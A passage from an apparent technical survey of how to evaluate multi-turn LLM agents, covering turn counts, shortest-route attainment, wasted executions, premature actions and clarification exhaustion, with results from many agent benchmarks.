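When a single number is needed, the restricted mean is a good choice. It is the average number of turns until success, with failed episodes counted as using the full turn limit. Agent A's restricted mean is 6.2, the same as its mean over all episodes. Agent B's is 5.0, compared with a mean of 3.0 over all episodes, because ending quickly with a wrong booking no longer lowers the average.

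*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used Kaplan–Meier curves and restricted means to analyze a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward or wait for a larger one. Agents took the small reward in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, and the researchers treated the rest as censored at step 20. Taking the small reward was the only way to end a run early, so there was no competing event. It also counted as failure, so a higher restricted mean is better in this study.

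### Comparing turns with the fewest possible

Some requests need more turns than others, so a turn count alone doesn't show whether an agent was efficient. Dividing the count by a reference length for the task corrects for this, but the result depends on where the reference comes from. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, divided each agent's step count by a human reference length and averaged the ratio over the tasks the agent completed successfully. OpenAI's Operator averaged 2.6 times the reference length, while other agents were close to it. A human reference shows that a task can be done in that many steps, but a shorter route may exist.

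*DetourBench* (2026) uses tasks small enough for a program to find the shortest route by checking every possibility. Each task is a network of records and actions from a field such as customs, banking or logistics. Opening a record or taking an action counts as one access. Once the agent has discovered a record's identifier, it can open that record directly, so it uses no accesses to go back. An access is close to a tool call, and a model can request several in one response. The search finds L, the fewest accesses needed to reach the goal, and a route that uses exactly L.

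The benchmark's score for a success, called attainment, is L/C, where C is the number of accesses the agent used and L is the fewest it could have used. A score of 1 means the agent took a shortest route. Five models each tried 25 tasks three times, with a budget of 1.5 times L.

| Model | Success | Mean attainment in successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
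| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

GLM had the lowest success rate but took more direct routes than DeepSeek or Qwen when it succeeded. This held even on the 13 tasks that all five models solved, where GLM's attainment was 0.851, against 0.829 for Qwen and 0.824 for DeepSeek. Any success-only average should come with a matched comparison like this one, because the models may have succeeded on different tasks.

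Every model solved Task 3 on every attempt. The shortest route takes 15 accesses. Claude averaged 17.0 and GLM 21.7. Neither repeated an access or made an invalid one. GLM's extra accesses went to irrelevant records, such as unrelated software dependencies, so counting repeated actions would not have detected them.

For failures, the same search finds R, the number of accesses still needed when the episode ended. In Task 18, where L is 20 and the budget is 30, six attempts failed. DeepSeek and GLM each gave up once with one access still needed, and three attempts ran out of budget with one to three still needed. In the sixth, Qwen committed to the wrong plan and could not undo it. *DetourBench* gives no distance for that attempt because no number of extra turns would have led to success, which is consistent with the treatment of Agent B's wrong bookings.

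In 95 of the 99 failures in the whole test, the agent used up its budget. These runs ended a median of three accesses from the goal, and only 7.6% of their accesses were repeated or invalid. So most were near misses under a tight budget, though the designers did not test whether the agent would have succeeded with a larger one.

The main weakness of a shortest route is that it assumes a planner who already knows everything. For the request "Please book the budget review", such a planner would create the right event immediately, and every clarifying question would look like waste. DetourBench prevents this by requiring even the shortest route to collect the necessary evidence first. But the planner can still choose correctly among similar records the first time, while an agent without that knowledge may have to open two or three, so a score below 1 doesn't prove that the agent did anything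 unreasonable.

For meetings, this rule would add at least one question to the shortest route, raising it from 2 turns to 3. Agent A's average ratio would then be 1.67. B's would be a seemingly perfect 1.0, but that average would include 20 two-turn successes with a ratio of 0.67 each, which were possible only because B guessed the details and happened to be right.

### Few turns can mean haste, and many can mean care

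Turn counts have no fixed relation to quality. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) found that longer conversations tended to be worse. Twenty-five students used a browser extension to submit 194 of their ChatGPT conversations, with notes on what they had wanted and how it had gone. Students sent an average of 6.11 messages in failed conversations (median 4) and 3.12 in successful ones (median 2). The difference remained when the researchers capped the longest conversations at 10, 15 or 20 messages. Of the conversations with at least one follow-up, 30% failed, compared with 12% of those without.

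Length probably didn't cause the failures, since a bad answer leads to follow-up messages, and hard tasks produce both bad answers and longer conversations. Coding conversations averaged 5.32 messages and failed 32% of the time, while requests for planning and advice averaged 2.81 and failed 11.5% of the time. The students also chose which conversations to submit, so the failure rates may not reflect their ordinary use. Although there was no turn limit, the students' patience limited how long they continued. One student abandoned a long coding session because going on felt like too much work.

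Ojewale and colleagues warn that, without the user's judgement of the outcome, a turn count is "ambiguous at best and misleading at worst". One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and called it helpful, but noted that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate, which neither the conversation's length nor its rating would have shown.

Short conversations can be just as misleading. In *ToolTurns*, GPT-5.4-mini made 3.6 calls to outside services per conversation, the fewest of nine models, and received the highest efficiency score from a language-model judge. But it resolved only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 69.6% with a lower efficiency score. Because the judge scored efficiency separately from success, an agent could get a high efficiency score by making a few tidy calls and giving a fluent but wrong answer.

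A better test of haste is whether the agent asked for what it needed. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use apps on a person's behalf, compares an agent's questions with those the task required. In successful tasks, agents obtained all the required information, and 80% to 91% of their questions were necessary. In failed tasks, they obtained 37% to 40% of that information, and 40% to 47% of their questions were necessary. An agent that skips two essential questions and asks two useless ones uses a normal number of turns, so its turn count would not reveal either mistake.

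Extra turns may also come from the task rather than the agent, for example when the task doesn't say where to look. *DetourBench* reports a separate experiment in which four models attempted 40 problems in two versions. One version included a sentence pointing to a useful view of the records. The other omitted that sentence, but the view was still available and the shortest route was the same. Without the sentence, success fell by 41 percentage points. Even when a model succeeded on both versions, it took longer routes without the sentence, and its attainment dropped from 0.763 to 0.637 (95% interval for the drop, 0.099 to 0.156).

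Extra steps are sometimes worth taking. *An Illusion of Progress?* attributes Operator's long routes to exploring websites more thoroughly to complete more tasks, and reports that agents with shorter routes tended to commit to one approach and get stuck at dead ends. The longer routes also took more time, up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks.

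## Measuring wasted executions

A wrong booking and a useful question each use one turn, so a turn count can't tell them apart. Counting wasted executions can. An execution, such as creating an event, is wasted if it doesn't advance the user's actual goal because it was premature, wrong, invalid or redundant. The average over N episodes is

W = (premature + wrong + invalid + redundant) / N

### Counting rules

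Take the earlier request for a budget review, where the user wants 45 minutes on Thursday with Priya and Tom.

| Kind | Count a failed execution if | Example | What the checker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The system rejected it | Booking on a calendar that doesn't exist | The system's response |
| Redundant | It repeated completed work | Creating the same event twice | Which earlier executions succeeded |
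| Premature | The agent had not yet seen a fact it needed | Booking an hour before learning the length | The user's hidden instructions and everything the agent had seen |
| Wrong | The agent had seen every fact it needed but contradicted one | Booking Friday after the user said Thursday | The same as for premature |

An execution "failed" here if it did not advance the goal. The checker applies the rules from top to bottom and counts each execution once, under the first rule that fits. If the assistant knows the day but not the length and books an hour on the wrong day, the checker counts one premature execution, although the log can also include the day error.

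The checker first has to pick the executions out of the log. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did this automatically for AppWorld's simulated phone apps by taking every POST, PUT or DELETE request, the web request types that normally change data. The list needs a quick review by hand, because logging in often uses a POST request too.

Invalid executions are the easiest to identify. *Prefix Executability* (2026) describes a program that identifies them without a language-model judge. The program checks that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right format, that any stated preconditions hold, and that values carried over from earlier steps exist and have the right type.

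Counting redundant executions requires a rule for near-repeats. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of unnecessary tool calls, treats two calls as near-duplicates if they use the same tool, their arguments overlap by at least 80% and their outputs overlap by at least 90%. Overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number that appear in either. This works well for searches, but two identical bookings may return different event numbers, so comparing the state of the calendar is safer for executions.

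Identifying premature executions requires knowing which facts the agent needed. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks with missing, conflicting or distracting details, tests whether a hidden fact is needed by changing it and checking whether the required output changes. If a 45-minute meeting and a 60-minute meeting require different bookings, the agent needs to know the length. One answer can also make another unnecessary. For example, if Priya is free only at ten, the user's preference for an early start no longer matters.

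Some premature executions happen because the agent failed to check something itself, rather than because it asked the user too little. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asks for the items on an emailed checklist, and the agent orders everything in the shopping cart without checking the contents, which include three unrelated items. The agent didn't need to ask a question, since it could have opened the cart.

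Jiang and colleagues also sorted 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs from each of two benchmarks. On AppWorld, the agent had acted without the necessary information in 11 runs and contradicted information it had already seen in 10. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, the numbers were 8 and 20. These samples are small (the 95% interval for 11 out of 30 is about 22% to 54%), but they suggest that the balance between premature and wrong executions depends heavily on the environment. Looking things up before acting would help prevent premature executions but do little to prevent wrong ones.

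*From Evidence to Action* (2026) also traces many failures to incomplete investigation or premature action, across ten combinations of model and agent software. Some agents acted even when the researchers had withheld the decisive evidence.

### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant books 45 minutes without asking and happens to be right. The execution wasn't wasted, because the user has the right meeting, but the same habit will produce wrong bookings for other users. It is best to count this case separately, as an unsupported success. Wan and colleagues found that when instructions were imperfect, 22.7% of successes on their easier tasks were unsupported, including cases where the agent had skipped relevant files. Imperfect instructions lowered the success rate by 5.3 to 24.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and the supported success rate by 5.9 to 40.4 points.

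The assistant might test whether a room needs a manager's approval by placing a provisional hold and then releasing it. If the assistant could have looked this up, the hold was wasted. If it couldn't, and the hold affected nobody else, the hold is better classed as information gathering. So is a rejected call whose error message supplied a fact that was not available elsewhere.

Checkers will sometimes disagree about these cases. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar problem by separating strict waste from "detours", which looked reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary. A separate column for trials would serve the same purpose here.

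**A wrong booking that the agent later corrects** still counts as one wasted execution, because Priya and Tom may already have received the invitation. The correction uses a turn but isn't wasted, because it advances the goal. Under the stricter rule in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), the whole episode fails if the first relevant action is wrong. In one example, the agent found a calendar conflict but accepted the invitation instead of replying "tentative", and its later attempt to reschedule earned no credit.

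Corrections can also be incomplete. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks to add a company to a stock watchlist without naming it, and the agent guesses Apple. When the user names Zeta Corp, the agent adds it but leaves Apple on the list.

It makes sense for an agent to check the calendar again just before booking, since someone may have taken the slot, and lookups never add to W. Repeating an execution is riskier. If a booking request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the event exists, so it should check before sending the request again. A second request counts as redundant if the first one went through, even if the agent had no way of knowing, because the user now has two meetings.

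### Why zero waste can mean no action

Agent A, the invented cautious assistant, made no wrong bookings in 100 episodes, so its W is 0. Agent B made 30 wrong bookings that it corrected and 40 that it left in place, so its W is 70/100, or 0.7. B's 20 two-turn successes were lucky guesses, so it also had 0.2 unsupported successes per episode.

An assistant that never booked anything would also have a W of 0. Agent A's 40 failed episodes add nothing to its W because it made no bookings in them. Evaluators can show this by reporting how many episodes contained no execution (40 for A, none for B) and what share of executions were wasted. If A made one booking per success, its share is 0 out of 60, while B's is 70 out of 130, or 54%. For an assistant that never acts, the share is 0/0, which is undefined and so can't be mistaken for a perfect score.

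Training can produce agents like this. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with OTC-PO, an existing method that rewards correct answers reached with fewer tool calls. After 300 training steps, the model averaged 0.01 calls per attempt. In a longer run, it again stopped using tools altogether, and its training success rate also fell. To prevent this, the method in *CARE-PO* penalizes the model for not collecting necessary evidence.

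A low question count can mislead in the same way. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, each of the nine models requested fewer facts on average than the task required in its failed attempts at the easier tasks.

### Why severity matters

W counts a rejected request and a mistaken payment equally. Suppose one agent sends ten bookings with a badly formatted date and the system rejects them all, while another pays a £4,000 invoice to the wrong supplier and can't get the money back. The first agent has ten wasted executions and the second has one, but the second did far more damage. The log should therefore record whether each wasted execution changed anything, whether it affected other people, whether the agent could undo it, and whether the agent did.

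In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) used τ-bench runs from three models to estimate how much more state-changing actions matter than lookups. They compared the number of each in a run with the number in a reference solution, then used logistic regression to predict success from the differences. Each extra or missing state-changing action was associated with a 55% to 96% reduction in the odds of success, depending on the model and the set of tasks. For lookups and other actions that change nothing, the reduction was 1% to 19%. If a run has a 60% chance of success, a 55% cut in the odds lowers that chance to 40%, and a 96% cut lowers it to about 6%.

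State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps, so a count of extra steps would mostly include harmless steps. But τ-bench's exact-match scoring explains part of the difference, because its rules usually fail a task for an extra change and never for an extra lookup. The regression gives every change the same weight, so it can't show whether a mistaken refund is worse than a mistaken address.

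### Answering too early in a conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models perform when a user reveals the details of a request gradually. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, and split each one into pieces. In one example, the simulated user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for his snowball fight. In later turns, the user reveals how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt.

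The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces across several messages than when it arrived complete. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their score with the complete instruction, so rewording the instruction into pieces explains little of the drop.

For the programming and arithmetic tasks, Laban and colleagues grouped the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer:

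| First attempt, as a share of the conversation | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| 80–100% | 64.4 |

On the other four kinds of task, models usually attempted an answer in the first turn, which left too little variation to compare.

These answers changed nothing outside the conversation, so they resemble premature executions but aren't examples of them. The user kept revealing details after a wrong answer, yet early attempts were still associated with lower scores, possibly because models build on their earlier wrong answers. Correct programs averaged 850 characters when the instruction arrived in pieces and 668 when it arrived complete, which suggests that the longer programs still contained code from earlier attempts.

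The models chose when to answer, so the table doesn't prove that waiting causes better answers. The grouping may also exaggerate the pattern, because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the percentages refer to the turns actually taken, every conversation with a correct first attempt automatically falls into the last group. Not every model improved steadily, either; DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 66.4 in the fourth group to 50.2 in the last.

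The models in that study are now old, but the problem persists. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% on arithmetic problems for its own set of models, and a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to models misreading what the user wants rather than to a lack of ability, which is consistent with the success of the training.

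### When the missing detail arrives late

Researchers can measure how much delay harms an agent's work by controlling when the agent receives missing information. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a detail from the instructions of 84 task variants and turned off the agent's ability to ask questions. They then supplied the detail in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model typically took with complete instructions. In other runs, the agent had complete instructions from the start or never received the detail. The experiment included four models and more than 6,000 runs.

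Gulati and colleagues counted an action as wasted if it came before the message and did not appear in the run with complete instructions:

| Wasted actions, by when the detail arrived | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, simulated office work | 0.0% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| MCP-Atlas, tasks with many real tools | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
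| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 0.7 actions | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

The percentages understate how much waste grows when the message comes later, because each is a share of the actions taken before the message, and that number grows too. On an MCP-Atlas task that normally takes 20 actions, 38.4% of the first 2 actions is about 0.8 wasted actions, and 52.9% of the first 18 is about 9.5.

This measure is broader than W and gives an upper limit on waste. It includes lookups as well as executions, and it counts useful exploration as waste. In one task, for example, agents that didn't know which database table held the customer records found it by listing the tables. Some of the 38.4% may not be waste, since even two runs with complete instructions can take different routes.

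More waste did not always mean less success. The next table gives pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, for two of the benchmarks. A missing goal leaves the desired result unclear, a missing input leaves out where to find the data, a missing constraint leaves out a rule, and missing context leaves out background knowledge.

| Missing detail | Arrived at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
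|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: context | 92% | 67% | 92% | 75% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early nearly doubled success, and learning it at 90% made no difference. The paper's abstract claims that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The results for missing inputs on MCP-Atlas fit that claim, but on SWE-Bench Pro agents did better with a detail at 90% than without it in all four categories. Each row rests on only 12 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the exact differences are uncertain. The benchmarks probably differ because a coding agent can easily fix early mistakes by rewriting its patch before anyone uses it.

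### What happens when the waste is removed

Ye and colleagues first measured how many tool calls were unnecessary. A language-model judge examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, files and code. It found that agents could have deleted 68% of all calls or merged them with a neighbouring call. At least one such call appeared in 183 of the runs, in three forms that often occurred together:

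| Problem | Share of the 183 runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned nothing new and useful | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeats of earlier calls | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Searching elsewhere after ignoring a useful clue | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The most common problem had the weakest link with failure, which is another reason not to rely on a raw count.

Training with *CARE-PO*, which has a low-effort and a high-effort setting, then reduced the number of calls. On GAIA, the low-effort setting cut the 9-billion-parameter model's average from 8.26 calls to 3.42, while its success rate barely changed, from 40.2% to 39.8%. The high-effort setting averaged 4.44 calls and succeeded 43.8% of the time. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the low-effort setting halved the calls and raised the success rate from 51.3% to 57.4%.

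The savings did not carry over to four sets of shorter questions that were not used in training, where the 9-billion-parameter model's success fell at both settings. On one of them, 2Wiki, it dropped from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. There was less to cut on these questions. Even on GAIA, the judge rated about 21% of the calls removed at low effort as necessary.

Zeng and colleagues looked at wasted text as well as wasted calls, in runs by six recent models on customer service, software repair and general tool use. They defined strict waste as repeating information already in the conversation, fetching unchanged information again, and padding. Strict waste and detours together made up about 18% of the tokens the agents produced, and detours were usually the largest part.

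They then deleted repetition and padding from Kimi-K3's reasoning while it worked. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 41% of the reasoning, and success went from 89.0% to 89.5%. On MCP-Atlas, it removed 46%, and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0% on MCP-Atlas. Even text that looks like padding can matter at the start of a task. In a separate test on MCP-Atlas, deleting it after the first turn and then letting the agent continue lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%.

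The judge also missed some waste. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents kept trying to install software they could no longer download. They produced far more output, but the judge marked a smaller share of it as waste because each retry looked reasonable on its own.

One study mostly cut searches and the other cut reasoning, so neither removed wasted executions specifically. Jiang and colleagues came closer by adding a second agent that checks each state-changing action, looks up missing facts and can block the action. Together with a prompt to explore first, this raised GPT-5-mini's success on AppWorld's harder tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. Cuadron and colleagues built a system that asks the user to confirm every state-changing action and gives the agent reminders and a shortened history. It raised success on τ-bench, but it interrupts the user about once every six turns,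 and under a tight turn limit the agent may need those turns to finish.

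## Running out of turns while still asking

An agent can avoid wasted executions by asking questions and still run out of turns before it books anything. An evaluator can recognise this failure, clarification exhaustion, by three conditions in the log:

- The turn limit ended the episode.
- More than half of the agent's turns were clarifying questions.
- The agent did not carry out the task.

The studies below have no settled name for this failure and set no threshold for it, so the cutoff of half the turns is a judgement call. With a limit of 8 turns, an episode with five questions qualifies and one with four doesn't, although both may have failed for similar reasons. Publishing the number of questions in each cut-off episode lets readers apply a different cutoff.

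Requests for permission should be counted separately from requests for missing information. An agent that asks "Shall I book Thursday at ten?" uses a turn to get consent, which some policies require.

### Did the agent have enough to act?

The three conditions don't explain why the agent was still asking. In the budget review example, with a limit of 8 turns, the assistant needs the day, the length and the attendees. Once it has them, it needs three more turns, two for calendar lookups and one for the booking.

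| When the last necessary fact arrives | What went wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 5 or earlier | The agent had time to book but kept asking | A better rule for when to stop asking |
| Turns 6 to 8 | The agent learned everything too late | Asking for several details at once, or a higher limit |
| Never | The questions did not obtain what the agent needed | Better questions, or a more reliable simulated user |

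An agent that learns the last fact it needs at turn s and then takes r more turns to complete the task can finish if s + r ≤ T, where T is the turn limit. Finding s requires access to the user's hidden instructions, as does identifying a premature execution.

### Failures that look similar

Several other problems can leave an agent with nothing done at the end of an episode:

| Problem | How to recognise it |
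|---|---|
| Tool-call loop | Most turns are repeated or rejected tool calls |
| Long deliberation | Tokens or clock time run out after only a few turns |
| Giving up | The agent ends the episode before the limit |
| Unhelpful simulated user | The agent asks for the right fact, but the reply omits it or contradicts the hidden instructions |
| Limit too short | Even the shortest route, including the necessary questions, exceeds the limit |

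An unhelpful user or a short limit can also cause clarification exhaustion, so an evaluator should check for both before blaming the agent.

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a test of agents that handle customer records, describe a run in which Grok 4.6 only had to tell a customer the status of an order. The task didn't mention a PIN, but the agent asked for one, and the simulated customer made one up. The agent tried to log in with it 18 times, and the system rejected every attempt. The agent also looked up the order once and got the status "Delivered", but it kept asking for the same credentials instead of telling the customer.

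This run was a tool-call loop, which the simulated customer helped to start by inventing the PIN. The agent made 19 tool calls, at least half of its moves, and the run ended at a 600-second time limit after 19 of a possible 30 exchanges with the customer. It resembles clarification exhaustion because the agent already had the answer and was still asking when the run ended. The run doesn't show that such loops are common, since it came from an earlier setup, and none of the 16 systems in the benchmark's main ranking timed out on any of its 555 tasks.

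In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) sorted failed episodes by where they stopped. They took 18 retail tasks from τ-bench and changed who held the information and the tools. In the hardest setting, the agent had no tools and had to work through six simulated participants with different roles. Nobody told it who could do what, and a participant who couldn't help never referred it to one who could. Four GPT models attempted each task three times, and 118 of the 216 attempts failed.

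| Label | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested | No action attempted; the agent never approached the source of any missing fact | 12 |
| Requested but not obtained | No action attempted; the agent approached a source but a needed fact was still missing | 72 |
| Obtained but not delivered | No action attempted, although the agent had every required fact | 10 |
| Delivered but incorrect | The agent acted, but its actions were wrong or incomplete | 19 |
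| Correct but unconfirmed | The agent took the right actions and the task failed anyway | 5 |

"Obtained but not delivered" describes an agent that has enough information to act but doesn't, and "requested but not obtained" describes one that asks for information but never gets it. In this setting, failing to get information was much more common than failing to use it. When the agent had the tools itself, only 10 of 36 failures ended without an attempted action, and the most common problem was acting incorrectly.

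None of these failures was clarification exhaustion, though, because the longest episode took 150 turns and the limit was 300. A label for where an episode stopped is therefore most useful alongside a record of what ended it.

Hsu and Lu also can't tell from the labels whether the agent asked badly or a participant answered badly, since the participants were language models too. The agent seems to have mattered, because failures to get information fell from 37 of 54 attempts for GPT-5.2 to 10 of 54 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same model playing the participants. The weakest model, which succeeded 13% of the time, also took the most actions, 33.2 per episode.

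### A calendar agent that can ask or act

*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) is the closest study of clarification exhaustion, and its task is very similar to the meeting example. Agents must create a calendar event with a date, start time, duration and list of attendees. The correct event is always a 30-minute meeting with Jack at 11:30 on 17 February 2026. The user's request leaves out zero to four of these details. Some requests also replace a detail with a vague reference, such as "Jack's usual slot".

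On each turn, the agent either asks a question or executes by writing the event. If the event is incomplete or wrong, the agent has used up that turn and continues. The simulated user knows every detail but gives only those the agent asks for.

The limit of six turns is long enough for the task. Sun describes it as the smallest budget that allows four separate questions and an execution, but those take only five turns, leaving one spare.

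Sun compared three methods, all of which use the same prompt to write the event:

- **Retry** executes on every turn and never asks.
- **Prompt-Clarify** gives the model a short prompt that lists the four details and lets it choose between asking and executing.
- **Decision-Centric** estimates whether the agent has enough information, then applies a fixed rule.

For the estimate, a language model reads the conversation and marks each detail as provided or missing. Ordinary code then calculates a sufficiency score, p = (details provided)/4. A detail that the model has marked as provided stays that way for the rest of the episode. The rule has three branches, which the code checks in order:

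1. If the last action was a failed execution, ask.
2. If p = 1, execute.
3. Otherwise, ask for all the missing details in one question.

For "Schedule a meeting with Jack at 11:30", the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The agent asks for the date and duration together. The user supplies them, which raises the score to 1, and the agent executes the request. The episode takes two turns.

Each method ran ten times on each of the eight requests. The results below are for Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model, averaged over the two kinds of incomplete request.

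| Missing details | Method | Success | Questions | Wasted executions | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prompt-Clarify | 100% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| | Decision-Centric | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Prompt-Clarify | 100% | 1.25 | 1.35 | 3.85 |
| | Decision-Centric | 100% | 1.65 | 0.65 | 3.30 |
| 2 | Prompt-Clarify | 75% | 2.25 | 2.20 | 5.45 |
| | Decision-Centric | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
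| 3 | Prompt-Clarify | 60% | 2.80 | 2.20 | 5.60 |
| | Decision-Centric | 100% | 1.55 | 0.55 | 3.10 |
| 4 | Prompt-Clarify | 10% | 3.00 | 2.90 | 6.00 |
| | Decision-Centric | 100% | 1.40 | 0.10 | 2.50 |

Retry succeeded when the request was complete. On every other request, it used all six turns on wasted executions and failed.

With all four details missing, Retry and Prompt-Clarify had nearly the same success rates, 0% and 10%. Both ran out of turns, but Retry never asked anything, while Prompt-Clarify averaged three questions and nearly three wasted executions. Neither result is clear evidence of clarification exhaustion. Granite's main problem was acting too soon. When one detail was missing, it began by executing in 90% of runs.

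#### Evidence of actual exhaustion

Sun repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B. Prompt-Clarify averaged between 5.5 and 6 turns on every request, even the complete one, for which one turn was enough. It succeeded on that request in only 7 of 10 runs. Sun describes the model as "exhausting the budget in clarification" but doesn't report how many of its turns were questions and how many were executions.

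Because the request was complete, nearly all the turns before execution in the Prompt-Clarify runs were probably questions about details the user had already given. Retry, with the same model and the same event-writing prompt, succeeded on its first execution in all ten runs, so a Prompt-Clarify run should also have ended as soon as the model executed. If the three failures used all six turns, the seven successes still averaged about 5.3 turns.

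Those three failures are the best evidence here of an agent that kept asking questions until its turns ran out, even though it had enough information to act. Three runs by a small model from 2024 are weak evidence, though. The extra conversation may also have confused the model and caused some executions to fail.

The Decision-Centric method led to the other kind of turn exhaustion, in which the agent's questions never obtain the information it needs. When only the duration was missing, Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. In the main failures, the estimate was correct (p = 0.75) and the rule correctly called for a question, but the model that wrote the questions asked about the date and time, which the user had already given. Without the duration, the agent could not execute the task and kept asking until it reached the turn limit.

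Sun fixed this by changing one prompt so that the model could ask only about details listed as missing. Success rose from 5 to 10 runs out of 10. Finding this fix required a log of the score, the missing details and the text of each question, since neither the success rate alone nor a count of questions would have been enough.

A different failure remained. Given "Schedule a meeting with the usual team", Llama marked the attendees as provided and wrote "the usual team" into the event, which the checker rejected. The rule then forced a question, but the user replied "Yes" without naming anyone. Because the attendees stayed marked as provided, the rule would execute again on the next turn. An agent stuck in this pattern alternates between wasted executions and useless questions. In six turns it asks three questions, just short of the cutoff for clarification exhaustion.

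#### How much the explicit rule explains

Sun argues that separating the estimate from the decision makes agents more reliable and their failures easier to locate. The Llama repair is good evidence that failures are easier to locate. The comparison of success rates is harder to interpret, because Decision-Centric has other advantages. It asks for everything missing in one question and can't execute twice in a row after a failure. The Prompt-Clarify prompt doesn't include instructions to do either, or mention the six-turn limit. Instructing the model to ask for all missing details at once might have closed much of the gap.

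The method also depends on a complete checklist of four details. Many real tasks have no such list. For example, an agent helping to plan a conference might not know which details matter until it has started. The samples are also small, so even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

In another of Sun's experiments, agents ran out of turns because they asked too little. The agent had to find one person among 200 from a partial description that matched 13 people. It had five turns, and could use each to ask for another detail or visit a candidate. Retry, which never asked, made 3.7 wrong visits per run and succeeded 45% of the time. A prompted agent asked 1.55 questions, made 1.35 wrong visits and succeeded 85% of the time. With added advice about when to ask, it asked 2.0 questions, made 0.6 wrong visits and succeeded 95% of the time. Telling these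 agents to ask less because they were hitting the limit would have made them worse.

### Turns, tokens and repeated lookups

On larger benchmarks, the available evidence groups long conversations with other ways of running out. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, examined failed runs from five benchmarks, with limits of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task. They checked that every task was solvable within both limits. The counts for GPT-4.1, on 30 tasks from each benchmark, were:

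| Benchmark | Failures | Ran out of turns or tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 11 | 5 |
| Customer records (CRM) | 6 | 5 |
| Airline | 12 | 2 |
| File system | 13 | 0 |
| Medical records | 11 | 0 |

Retail and CRM have the same count in the last column, but for different reasons. In CRM, the agents mostly ran out of tokens. One tool could return more than 200 customer cases, and the agent then had to copy them into another tool call to calculate an average. Asking the user questions didn't cause these failures, and a higher turn limit would not have prevented them.

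In retail, the main problem was running out of turns. The agents held long conversations with the customer or looked up the same products repeatedly, and they routinely spent four to seven turns retrieving the customer's profile and orders. Clarification exhaustion could account for at most five of the 30 retail tasks, because the category includes both conversations and lookups. The true number is probably lower, since a long conversation can also consist of explanations and requests for permission.

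Song and colleagues then changed the tools so that looking up a customer's profile also returned the orders. Three of the five retail tasks went from failure to success. Saving lookups was enough to fix these tasks, so questions can't have been the only obstacle. In CRM, returning the average together with the cases also fixed three of the five tasks.

Fixing one problem can also make exhaustion more common, so a rising exhaustion rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has got worse. On the medical tasks, agents had often failed because they didn't retrieve a patient's full history. After Song and colleagues made the rest of the history easier to find, those failures disappeared, but agents ran out of resources on four tasks, up from none. They were doing more of the necessary work, and some hit the token limit while doing it.

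### How common is asking too much?

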